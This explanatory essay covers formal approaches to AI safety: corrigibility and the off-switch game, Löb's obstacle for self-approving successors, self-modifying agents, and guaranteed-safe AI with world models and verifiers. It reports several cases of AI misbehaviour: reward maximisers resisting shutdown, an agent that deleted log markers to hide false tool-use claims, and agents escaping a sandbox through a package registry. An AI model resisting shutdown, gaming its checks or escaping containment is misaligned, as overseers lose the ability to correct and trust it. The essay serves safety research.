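The computation needed to find U depends on the limits placed on the simulation. If the brain thinks for a fixed number of simulated years in an environment with a fixed amount of memory, a large enough finite computer can run the whole simulation and output U. If the brain may continue until it is satisfied, it might never finish, and deciding whether U exists could require a halting oracle. An AI on a real computer would have to estimate U. Mathematicians can closely estimate how many primes lie below a given number without counting them, but they have no comparable formula for what someone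 would think after 300 years.

Unlimited computation doesn't help identify the person, because showing that a mathematical object accurately models a particular brain depends on measurements. The designers could define the brain as the simplest program that reproduces a long recording of its activity. But many programs would fit the recording and then diverge over the centuries, and simulated beings with their own aims might be running some of them, as in the malign prior argument. Also, nobody can prove that a person would still be sane or kind after centuries in a simulator.

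In the online discussion *formalizing value extrapolation*, one participant objected that the AI could influence the process that defines its goal, even though that process is a fixed calculation. The process might output just a number for the AI to maximise, and the simulated person may try to predict what the AI will do. The AI could then choose its behaviour so that this prediction leads the person to settle on a goal that is easy to maximise. The objection fails if the person never reasons about the AI, but a rule against such reasoning would be another part of the environment that the designers have to get right.

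Christiano later changed the definition to rely on people living in the world the AI brings about, with the AI protecting them while they decide what they want. He did this partly because even a very powerful AI might be unable to reason about the abstract version, and partly because the people in that version were so unlike real ones that they might reach bad conclusions. The new version needs much less computation, but it depends on getting truthful answers from the AI about those people and their future.

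Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a much shorter definition, in which the utility of a world is how good the writer would judge it to be "after an idealized process of reflection". A program using this definition would need a routine that nobody has written, as would a program that used the "ideal goodness" of a chess move. The entry adds that an agent must also have a definition of what it means for a world to result from an action, and proposes leaving that to the AI as well.

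### How much people would have to communicate

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies how much people and machines would have to tell each other in order to agree. The model works as follows:

1. There are N agents, some of them people and some AIs, and M tasks. Each task has D possible states and an objective that gives every state a score between 0 and 1.
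2. Each agent starts with its own probabilities for the states, and with partial knowledge of which one is real.
3. The agents exchange messages, such as their current estimates of the score, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.
4. They agree when, for every task and every pair of agents, the two estimates differ by at most ε with a probability above 1 − δ.

Nayebi proves that, for some objectives and starting beliefs, every possible method of communication needs at least on the order of

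**M · N² · log(1/ε) bits.**

The term log(1/ε) is roughly the number of binary digits needed to state a score to within ε, and N² grows with the number of pairs of agents. Ignoring a constant factor, ten agents with five objectives and ε = 0.01 need about 3,300 bits. With a million objectives, they need about 660 million. The bound holds even for agents with unlimited computation because it measures the information they must exchange, and more computation doesn't let an agent deduce information it hasn't received.

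The bound is higher for a narrower class of methods, in which each message changes beliefs only gradually and the agents first establish shared starting beliefs in a particular way. It rises to the order of M · N² · (Dν + log(1/ε)), where D is the number of states and ν measures how far apart the starting beliefs are. This is much worse because D can be extremely large.

Computing power affects how long agreement takes. Nayebi shows that agents with unlimited computing power always reach agreement, after at most on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. For limited agents that must estimate each other's beliefs by sampling, the guaranteed time grows exponentially. In one example with two agents and a single task, the bound on the number of operations far exceeds the number of atoms in the universe, even with ε and δ both at one half. This is an upper bound for one method, so another method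 might be faster.

Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is inherently intractable, but the general bound is too weak to show this. It grows only in proportion to M, the number of separate objectives, so it makes the task intractable only if M is enormous, and nobody has shown that human values are that numerous. The bound also describes a worst case, whereas real people share many beliefs.

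Agreement is also not the same as safety. Agents can agree on the expected score of an objective that leaves out something vital, and an AI that reliably stops when people tell it to could be safe while disagreeing with them about almost everything. The model also requires every pair of people to agree, although human societies function without such agreement. The result still supports Nayebi's more modest advice to aim for a small set of objectives.

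### Defining harm

Avoiding harm is one candidate for a small set of safety requirements. In 2022 Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson proposed that an action harms someone to the extent that it leaves them worse off than a default action would have.

Suppose half of all patients with some disease survive without treatment. Drug A cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive in total. Drug B cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction, so 80% survive with it too. An agent that maximises the survival rate has no preference between them. But half of the patients drug B kills would have survived untreated, so drug B harms 10% of patients and drug A harms none. Richens and his colleagues proved that agents whose objectives ignore what would have happened had they acted differently can choose needlessly harmful actions when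 their circumstances change.

A trial that records only who survives gives the same result for both drugs, however many patients take part. No trial can observe the same patient both with and without treatment, so telling the drugs apart requires a causal model of how they work. A computer can calculate the harm if it is given that model, but it can't work out the model from the data, because the data fit several models that imply different amounts of harm.

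The definition also depends on the default. A doctor who withholds a cure does harm if the default is to treat, but not if the default is to do nothing. Backup causes are another difficulty. If a second poisoner would have killed the victim anyway, the first leaves the victim no worse off and so does no harm by this definition. "Worse off" also refers to a utility function for the person, so applying the definition still requires inferring what that person wants.

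### Letting people switch the machine off

A different small target is corrigibility, which means that an agent stays open to correction and shutdown. It doesn't require a theory of what people value. Nate Soares and three co-authors proposed five conditions for it in 2015, which Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates:

- The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
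- It doesn't stop people from pressing the button.
- It doesn't try to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
- Any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise it pursues its task normally.

These conditions are hard to satisfy together. If finishing the task is worth 80 and being shut down is worth 0, a reward maximiser will try to stop anyone from pressing the shutdown button. If the designers make shutdown worth 100, it will try to get someone to press the button. If both are worth exactly 80, a slight disadvantage to either outcome will make it pursue the other.

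In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others introduced in 2017, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Suppose it believes that its planned action is worth 10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows whether the action is good and allows it only if it is, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. So the robot waits without being told to obey. According to *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), the off-switch theorem requires the robot to be uncertain about the value of acting and to treat the person's choice as evidence about it.

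The robot's incentive to defer weakens as it learns. If the person decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, and the robot defers as long as e is below 40%. Once the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10e, so it defers only if e is below 1%. Unlimited computation makes this worse, because it lets the robot become more certain from the same data.

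That certainty may also be mistaken. Ryan Carey later gave counterexamples in which the designers made errors in the robot's model of the possible rewards. If none of the reward functions the robot considers makes the action harmful, an order to stop gives it no reason to stop. The safety argument therefore relies on the realizability assumption for values too.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) instead adds a safety layer to a utility-maximising agent. The layer cancels the agent's incentive to resist changes to its goals. Holtman proves that the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile" universes, where the agent also has an incentive to protect key parts of the layer. Hostile universes may contain forces strong enough to break it, so the guarantee depends on which worlds M includes.

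### Making deference part of the goal

Nayebi starts with an impossibility result. No single reward function satisfies all five conditions in every world with these three features: an off action that leads to zero reward forever, an action that replaces all later rewards with a number more than twice the normal maximum, and catastrophic states that still earn positive reward. But the second feature lets the agent take over its reward, and the third assumes that the designers' reward is already wrong. The result therefore shows that a flawed and unprotected reward isn't enough, but it doesn't rule out better ones.

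Nayebi's alternative adds up five separate scores, with weights chosen so that safety outweighs the task. The weights here are an example that meets the conditions of the theorem when the task score lies between −1 and 1 and any avoidable impact costs at least half a point before weighting:

| Score | How the agent earns it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | 10 |
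| Switch access | 0 if the switch is as likely to work as before, down to −1 if not | 7 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything it says is true, −1 otherwise | 6 |
| Low impact | 0 if its action leaves a list of other goals equally attainable, down to −1 if not | 5 |
| Task | Between −1 and 1 | 1 |

The agent scores 20 points more on deference by waiting than by acting. Acting could gain it at most 12 points on truthfulness, 5 on impact and 2 on the task, 19 in total, and nothing on switch access, because waiting leaves the switch alone. The agent therefore waits. Nayebi's first theorem is that, in a game with one round, every optimal policy waits for approval, keeps the switch working, tells the truth, avoids unnecessary impact and only then maximises the task score. Unlike in the off-switch game, the agent defers even if it is certain and the person often makes mistakes.

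The proof is short because the goal directly rewards the behaviour that the theorem requires. The hard part is defining the scores. The truthfulness score, for example, applies to a finite language in which somebody has already specified which states of the world make each sentence true. For a system that can talk about anything, writing that specification is a large part of the original problem.

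Corrigibility also doesn't guarantee good results. Nayebi proves that an agent can meet all the one-round conditions and still do more harm than good on average. Nayebi rules this out by assuming that the overseer switches the agent off whenever its action looks worse than shutdown, given what the overseer knows, and that immediate shutdown isn't harmful on average. An overseer who can't follow a complicated plan may satisfy the first assumption and still approve a disaster, because the guarantee covers only averages.

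A second theorem allows for errors in learning the scores and in planning. With the example weights, the probability of a violation is at most 3.2ε, where ε is the planning error plus four times the error in the total score. If ε is 0.01, the bound is 3.2%. Nayebi's abstract describes scores learned to a given mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the error in every possible history. Training measures average error on the data, so a system with a tiny average error can still be badly wrong in situations the data did not include.

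The theorem for many rounds has a more restrictive condition. It requires each safety margin to exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ). Here the discount factor γ is the value of a reward in the next round relative to the same reward now, and S is the sum of the four safety weights and the largest possible size of the weighted task score. The low-impact margin is always less than the low-impact weight, w, and S is more than 4w because it includes w and three larger weights. So w must exceed 8wγ/(1 − γ), which is possible only if γ is below 1/9. The theorem as stated therefore covers only agents that value a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights for more far-sighted agents, but no choice of weights avoids this limit. More patient agents may also be safe, but showing this would require a different proof.

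Nayebi meets the condition about new agents by defining the operation that creates them to copy the five scores unchanged. The earlier reduction from the halting problem also shows that no general procedure can determine whether one of these agents will ever misbehave after an attacker alters it. An agent that designs a more capable successor, instead of copying its own goals into a new process, would have to prove that the successor still has those goals.

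## Proving that a successor is safe

An AGI that could do most intellectual work could also do AI research, so it might build a successor or rewrite its own code. A safety theorem about the first version is of little use unless it also covers later versions.

The first version isn't large enough to simulate a more capable successor. It also can't predict all the successor's choices by a method that needs less computation, since an agent that could do this would already be as capable as the successor. It therefore has to judge the successor's design. The wiki entry *Vingean reflection*, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, compares this to the position of Deep Blue's programmers. They couldn't foresee its moves against Kasparov, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, which justified their belief that it would try to win and be good at it.

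*Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 MIRI report by Fallenstein and Soares, examines how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the problem for agents that act only on mathematical proofs. They called an agent "tiling" if it can approve a successor of the same design, because the design then repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor.

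### Löb's theorem and the obstacle

Call the first agent the parent. It takes an action only when it finds a proof in a theory T that the action is safe, and it is considering a successor that follows the same rule on faster hardware. The parent needs a proof in T that the successor is safe. The obvious argument is:

1. The successor takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
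3. So every action the successor takes is safe.

The parent can establish line 1 by reading the successor's code, but line 2 causes trouble. Logicians write □P for "T proves P", so the parent needs T to prove □P → P whenever P is a statement that some action is safe. In 1955 Martin Löb proved a theorem that applies to any theory T of the usual kind that includes basic arithmetic:

**If T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P.**

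The symbol ⊢ means "proves". In words, T can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" only if T can prove P.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □P → P, and add the axiom "P is false" to T. The enlarged theory proves that T has no proof of P, since such a proof would make P true. But if T has no proof of P, adding "P is false" to T can't produce a contradiction. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it is inconsistent. Since adding "P is false" to T produces a contradiction, T proves P.

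T therefore supports line 2 only for actions it can already prove safe. The parent would have to prove the successor's possible actions safe one by one, which is the work it was meant to hand over. If T proved □P → P for every P, it would also prove every P, including 0 = 1.

A single forbidden action is enough to cause the problem. Suppose the successor could blow up the laboratory, and T proves that this is unsafe. To show that the successor will never do it, the parent must show that T does not also prove the action is safe. But an inconsistent theory proves everything, so showing that there is even one statement T does not prove amounts to showing that T is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, the parent can't do that in T. The post *a simple model of the loebstacle* studies a similar case, an endless line of agents that can each continue, quit or explode. All of them should continue, but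 whether an agent can trust the next one depends on which proofs the next one looks for first.

This difficulty is known as the Löbian obstacle. The parent already relies on T for everything it does, and the successor would rely on it too, so anyone who trusts the parent's proofs has the same reason to trust the successor's. The parent can't turn that reason into a proof, but this isn't evidence that the successor is dangerous.

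### A chain of weaker theories

One way around the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker theory than the parent's. Let T1 be a theory that includes basic arithmetic. T2 is T1 plus the axiom "T1 is consistent", and T3 is T2 plus the axiom "T2 is consistent".

An agent that uses T2 can trust safety proofs in T1 because T2 has an axiom stating that T1 is consistent. If a program is unsafe, some finite run of it contains a violation. T1 can verify that run step by step, so T1 proves that the program is unsafe. If T1 also proved the program safe, it would be inconsistent, which the axiom rules out. Similarly, an agent that uses T3 can trust safety proofs in T2. So an agent with T3 can approve a successor with T2, which can approve a successor with T1. The chain ends there because the agent with T1 can't approve any successor that acts on proofs in T1.

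Starting with T100 allows 99 approvals instead of two. Even a theory that proves all the numbered theories consistent allows only finitely many, because the first successor has to use one particular theory, perhaps T1,000,000, and each later successor has to use a lower-numbered one. Successors are supposed to improve on their parents, and they can have faster hardware and better search methods, but each can prove less than its parent.

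In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015), Fallenstein and Kumar carried out one step of this kind in HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs in higher-order logic. They added the assumption that a certain very large infinite set exists, which let them construct a model of the logic inside the logic. The strengthened system can then use the rule "if this statement is provable in the original logic, it is true". To go further, they assumed an infinite hierarchy of such sets.

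The software project *climber* lets a system's logical strength rise instead of fall. In the full version, a language model proposes new axioms, and a small kernel admits them only if they come with a soundness certificate that passes a check in a separate, fixed language. This is a practical way to let an AI extend its own theory, but the fixed language limits how strong the theory can become, and someone outside the system has to trust that language.

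### Putting a task off forever

Letting T prove more about its own soundness can cause the opposite failure. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, no matter when. Each day's version may leave the button alone if it can prove that a later version will press it. If T proved □P → P for claims of this kind, today's version could argue that tomorrow's version will either press the button or leave it after proving that a later version will press it. Since whatever tomorrow's version proves is true, some later version presses the button in both cases. So today's version leaves the button alone. Every later version makes the same argument, and none of them ever presses it.

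This false reasoning is called the procrastination paradox. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows that, in one model based on formal logic, naive approaches lead either to this paradox or to the Löbian obstacle.

Pressing the button is a liveness property, and consistency isn't enough to make proofs of liveness reliable, because a consistent theory can prove that something will eventually happen when it never does. For example, if T is consistent, then so is T with the added axiom "a search for a contradiction in T eventually succeeds", although that search never succeeds. A consistent theory can't prove a false safety claim, because a violation would show up in a finite run.

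*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* reports technical solutions to both the obstacle and the paradox. One modifies "Marcello's Waterfall", a construction named after Herreshoff, so that the agent no longer procrastinates. The post doesn't present the solutions as final, but says that people have not clearly explained what is still wrong with them. One remaining concern is whether an agent can come to trust its own reasoning as it would trust any other reliable part of the world.

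### What more computation changes

Unlimited computation doesn't help the parent, because the proof it needs doesn't exist in T. An unbounded Turing machine can go through every proof in T without finding it.

A large finite computer helps only if the successor is much smaller than its parent. If the successor only considers proofs of up to a million symbols, the parent could go through them all and confirm that none would allow the successor to blow up the laboratory.

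A halting oracle can confirm that a search for a contradiction in T never ends. A parent with an oracle can therefore add the consistency of T as an axiom and approve a successor that has no oracle. If the successor also uses the oracle's answers in its proofs, its theory is stronger than T, and settling whether that theory is consistent requires, in general, a level-2 oracle, which the parent lacks.

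### Trust without certainty

Löb's theorem is about proof, and Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that it doesn't hold for reasoning with probabilities. This suggested that an agent might be able to trust its successor without being certain.

In the same year, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász studied a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Such a system must handle sentences like G: "This system gives G a probability below one half." If the system gave G a low probability and had exact access to that figure, it could verify that G is true, so it should give G a probability of 1. They solved this by giving the system access to its own probabilities to within any margin of error, but never exactly. It gives G a probability of exactly one half, and can't determine whether the true figure is slightly lower. This is close to how a reflective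 oracle avoids Turing's argument. Christiano and his colleagues proved that suitable probabilities exist, but Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) note in *Understanding Trust* that the system isn't computationally feasible.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors introduced in 2016, is an algorithm that an unbounded Turing machine can run. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that it hasn't yet proved or refuted. To do this, it simulates a market in which each statement has a share worth 1 if the statement is true. Simple programs trade the shares, and the prices serve as probabilities. The algorithm sets the prices so that no trader that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

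One theorem about logical induction establishes a form of self-trust. Roughly, if the algorithm supposes that its later self will give a statement a probability of more than 90%, it gives that statement a probability of at least about 90% now. It can do this without knowing what its later self will conclude, as the parent needed to do. The algorithm also becomes confident that T has no proof of a contradiction up to a given length, even when that length grows very fast.

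The theorem's weakness is the word "about". The error shrinks to zero in the long run, but the theorem puts no limit on how long it takes to become small, just as BoMAI's theorem put no limit on i₀. According to Demski and colleagues, the algorithm's early beliefs can be almost anything. A large enough finite computer can run the algorithm for any chosen number of steps, but the designer can't tell from the theorem how many steps are enough. The algorithm is also far too slow to be useful on real computers.

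Demski and colleagues instead define trust by preference. An agent trusts a later version of itself if, given the chance, it wouldn't prefer to modify that version. Their agents use updateless decision theory, so they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before making any observations. Demski and colleagues present their theorems as preliminary sketches.

The easiest theorem is about an agent that chooses its responses to all possible observations in one calculation. If its results depend only on its actions, not on how it thinks, it never strictly prefers to modify itself. But such an agent has already worked out all its later actions, so it avoids the problem Deep Blue's programmers faced.

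A second kind of agent makes each choice when the time comes, and knows only that its later versions will follow the same rule. It too never strictly prefers to modify itself, but the proof needs stronger assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes only one response and can't force further modifications.
- The agent's choices don't have coordination problems. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between, and it earns $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red, and it would do better to modify itself.
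- The agent can estimate the value of its later choice as well as if it knew what the choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

The last assumption is very strong, and *Tiling Without Omniscience*, a set of working notes, examines what happens without it. If the estimate is wrong by at most ε, self-modification can seem at most ε better than making no change, so the error doesn't grow during the proof. For the agent to eventually trust itself fully, the error must shrink to zero for all possible self-modifications together as the agent learns. The notes don't guarantee that this happens.

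Even without these assumptions, the theorems would apply equally to agents with bad goals.

### Machines that rewrite themselves

The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a design for an agent that can rewrite any part of its own code. One part of its program acts in the world while another searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial software, what the designers know about the environment, and a utility function that takes computing time into account. It makes a change only after proving that switching to the new code now has a higher expected utility than continuing to search. This comparison includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later.

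The machine may also rewrite the part of itself that searches for proofs, and here it meets the Löbian obstacle. Replacing a slow sorting routine with a faster one raises no logical difficulty. But if the new code includes a faster proof searcher that will approve further rewrites, the machine may have to show that rewrites approved by proof will be good before it can show that the new code is an improvement. This is the same claim as line 2 of the parent's argument.

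The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues published in 2025, replaces the proof with testing. They argue that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice. Their system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software, and repeats these steps:

1. Pick an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
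2. Let it examine its failures on earlier tasks and change its own code.
3. Test the new agent on a set of programming problems.
4. Add it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

Only the code around the language model changes. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. A separate run raised the score on the Polyglot benchmark from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had improved their own editing tools and added a way to compare several attempted solutions.

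Testing also rewarded the wrong behaviour. In one experiment, the researchers wanted the agents to stop falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the log markers that the researchers used to detect these claims. A Gödel machine with the same scoring rule could have proved that this change was beneficial, so proof would not have corrected the mistake in the specification.

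A good score also predicts little about later generations. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between a coding agent's benchmark score and how much its later self-modifications improve it. They suggest judging an agent by how well its descendants perform.

Gumbau Mezquita proves that testing can fail at every stage. Suppose the testers check each version on a finite list of inputs and approve it if it behaves well on all of them. For any such procedure, there is a sequence of versions that behave well on exactly the inputs their testers will try and badly on all others, so the testers approve every version even though all of them are unsafe. The proof gives no reason to think such a sequence is likely.

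### Whether safety survives the next change

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that nobody can carry an exact guarantee of safety forward through self-modification. Gumbau Mezquita models one round of self-modification as a function Φ that turns a program x into its next version, Φ(x). Φ preserves the status of x if x and Φ(x) are both safe or both unsafe. The theorem is that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every x whether Φ preserves its status. One condition is that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Another is that the new version's behaviour depends only on what the old version does, not on how the old version's code is written. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status under Φ.

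Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that, even if x is known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether Φ(x) will be. That doesn't follow, and the paper's own example shows why. There, a program counts as "safe" if it gives an output for every input, and Φ replaces it with a version that can give an output only for the input 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always answers "unsafe" is right about all their successors. The undecidable question is whether x itself is safe.

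The conclusion does hold for other choices of Φ. For example, Φ could turn a harmless program that stores the text of a machine M into the earlier two-stage program, which does harm only if M halts. So no single algorithm can predict, for every self-modifying system, whether the system will still be safe after its next change.

A system that accepts only changes that arrive with a proof doesn't need such a prediction. Suppose a small program, the gate, controls all updates, and a version counts as safe if it never does harm while it runs and never alters or bypasses the gate:

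1. The designers install a first version that has a proof of safety in T.
2. The current version may propose a replacement, together with a proof in T that the replacement is safe.
3. The gate checks the proof. If it is correct, the gate installs the replacement. Otherwise the current version stays in place.

Every version that runs has a safety proof in T, so if T is consistent, every version is safe, however many changes the system makes. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem doesn't apply, because this Φ never turns a safe program into an unsafe one. Φ also depends on how the code is written, since the proofs are about the code.

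Gumbau Mezquita objects that a system whose changes must carry proofs can't make a safe change if its proof is too complex. This is correct, and it is the main drawback of the design. A second objection is that checking each new version comes with no general guarantee of correctness. But the gate only has to check the steps of a finite proof, not determine whether an arbitrary program is safe. This also answers the claim that any adequate overseer of an AGI must itself be an AGI, and so need its own overseer, because a gate that only checks proofs can be much simpler than the system it controls.

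The paper's broadest claim is that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. The 100-euro account is a counterexample, because the program would stay within its limit even if M rewrote itself every day and its behaviour never stopped changing.

The gate avoids the Löbian obstacle because each proof covers only one version. If a proof had to show that the new version and all its successors were safe, the new version's reliance on T would bring back line 2. Instead, the designers argue once, from outside the system, that all the versions are safe, and they assume that T is consistent. But they have to keep T and the gate fixed. A later version that discovers a better theory can't use it to justify changes, and it can't replace the gate with a better one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted an agent that could approve a successor without any such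 fixed part, and the gate doesn't provide that.

The gate must also finish checking before the new version starts to run. As Gumbau Mezquita points out, a system that doesn't wait will act for a while without a certificate. Each proof covers only the worlds in the world model M, which the designers wrote before the later versions existed. A more capable version may be able to affect the world in ways M omits, and the gate would still accept its proof.

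## From the world model to the world

Like the gate, the sandbox that OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 before attacking Hugging Face was only as secure as the model behind it was accurate. Kang and Kim point out that OpenAI's tests relied on a model in which the package registry could only fetch packages, while the real registry could do more. A proof that the agents could never leave the modelled sandbox would have been valid, but they would still have escaped from the real one.

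Unlimited computation would have helped here, but only partly. The registry is a program, so a large enough computer could have modelled all of its code, checked every possible request and found the way out. Someone would still have had to realise that the registry belonged in the model, and to confirm that the copy on the servers matched the code. No calculation can establish these facts about particular machines.

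### What has to come from measurement

Suppose two models of a power grid agree as long as the grid's frequency stays above 49 hertz (Hz), and the frequency has never fallen below that. If it did, the generators would keep running in one model, but disconnect to prevent damage in the other, causing a blackout. Both models fit all the data, so working out everything they imply won't show which is true. The Solomonoff prior would favour the model with the shorter program, but the generators may not behave that way. Someone has to inspect or test the generators to find out. A halting oracle can't replace this test, because it only determines whether programs halt.

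Knowing all the laws of physics wouldn't be enough either. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, note that whether a molecule is toxic depends partly on the state of human cells, which nobody can deduce from physical laws. A prediction also needs the system's initial state, which has to be measured.

A very simple rule shows how much this can matter. The rule takes a number between 0 and 1 and, every second, doubles it and drops the whole-number part. In binary, each step deletes the first digit after the point and moves the others one place to the left. If someone has measured the starting number to 20 binary digits, an error of about one in a million, all the measured digits are gone after 20 seconds and the number could be anything between 0 and 1. The rule is fully known and the arithmetic is trivial, but each extra second of prediction requires a measurement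 twice as precise.

But a safety proof doesn't always need a prediction. Omohundro gives the example of a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass m, speed v and distance x from its resting point, and the spring has stiffness k, the energy E = ½mv² + ½kx² never changes. The weight can therefore never move further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. Proving that this limit holds for all time requires only an upper bound on the starting energy and the assumption that nobody pushes the weight later.

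In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) doubts that anyone will soon have such a proof about the human body. In 2022, researchers simulated a very simple cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life, which was about the limit at the time. A human body has around 36 trillion cells. Unlimited computation would remove this obstacle, but Dickson also describes how hard it is to collect the data. Scientists at Google took years to map about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes. A large enough computer could store the data, but someone would still have to scan the brain, and the map would describe one brain at one moment.

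### The guaranteed-safe framework

Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including Bengio, Tegmark, Omohundro, Seshia and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it has a quantitative safety guarantee based on a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model and the specification correspond to M and φ in a safety theorem. The verifier shows that the system satisfies the specification in the world model, or gives an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

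The definition sets two further conditions. The specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and should err on the side of treating too many outcomes as possible.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if someone built it successfully:

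| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people wrote | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for a few simple properties | Random variations on test templates |
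| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | Logic, with neural networks that link human concepts to physical states | An automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would eventually cover every input |
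| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. Unlimited computation would help most with the verifier, because it could finish a search over every input to a finite system. It would also help with world models at level 4. A simplified model is sound if it allows everything that the detailed system can do, so a safety proof for the simplified model also holds for the detailed one. Proving soundness down to physics takes an enormous amount of computation, but this would no longer be an obstacle. However, no amount of computation would raise the level of the specification or measure the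 state of the world that the model describes.

A Level 5 theorem covers every possible world, so it must hold in the real one without any measurement. This works for specifications about the system's own output, such as a rule that it never prints a certain word, but not for specifications about harm. For any output, even silence, there is some possible world in which that output leads to somebody's death. As Dalrymple and colleagues note, a specification about outcomes needs a world model.

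Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model. Many of the worst scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans. If an AI can do that, they argue, then a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. But a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do, while a plan needs only one course of action to work. An AI could succeed by choosing plans whose results are easy to predict, without having an accurate model of everything else. They argue more convincingly that every method for making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least states those assumptions so that others can challenge them.

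### Uncertainty inside the theorem

The world model can allow for several possible outcomes instead of predicting exactly what will happen. To model people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check all of them. A model of a street can include both a pedestrian who waits at the kerb and one who steps out. A model that lets pedestrians appear anywhere at any moment is even more cautious, but under that model no moving car could satisfy a rule against hitting them.

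The set can also contain probabilities. If the chance that a pedestrian steps out is somewhere between 0.1% and 2%, the verifier can use whichever value makes the car look least safe. This combines ordinary probability with Knightian uncertainty, in which people don't know the probabilities themselves.

The whole set may still be wrong. Suppose engineers have a proof that covers n steps, and they believe that the chance of the world departing from the model is at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues give this bound:

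**P(the system satisfies the specification for n steps) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ**

The proof establishes that the system is safe as long as the model is right. The engineers have to get ε from somewhere else.

### A controller for a power grid

Dalrymple and colleagues name power grids among the infrastructure that most needs securing. In a very simplified grid, a neural network controls batteries that keep the frequency close to 50 Hz. Let x be the present deviation from 50 Hz, u(x) the change that the batteries make over the next second, and d the change caused by everything else, such as a power station failing. The world model is:

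**next x = x + u(x) + d, where |d| ≤ 0.1 and |u(x)| ≤ 0.25**

The limit on u reflects the size of the batteries. The limit on d defines a set of worlds, one for each possible sequence of disturbances, and the model doesn't include probabilities for them. The specification is that |x| never exceeds 0.5 Hz.

The verifier needs to show that |x + u(x)| ≤ 0.4 whenever |x| ≤ 0.5. Even after a disturbance of up to 0.1, the next deviation is then at most 0.5, so a grid that starts within the limits always stays there. The verifier can prove this for all the infinitely many values of x by testing only some of them. Suppose the network's design ensures that x + u(x) never changes more than three times as fast as x. The verifier tests 1,001 values of x, spaced 0.001 Hz apart, so every other value is within 0.0005 Hz of a tested one. If |x + u(x)| is at most 0.398 at every tested value, it is at most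 0.3995 throughout the range.

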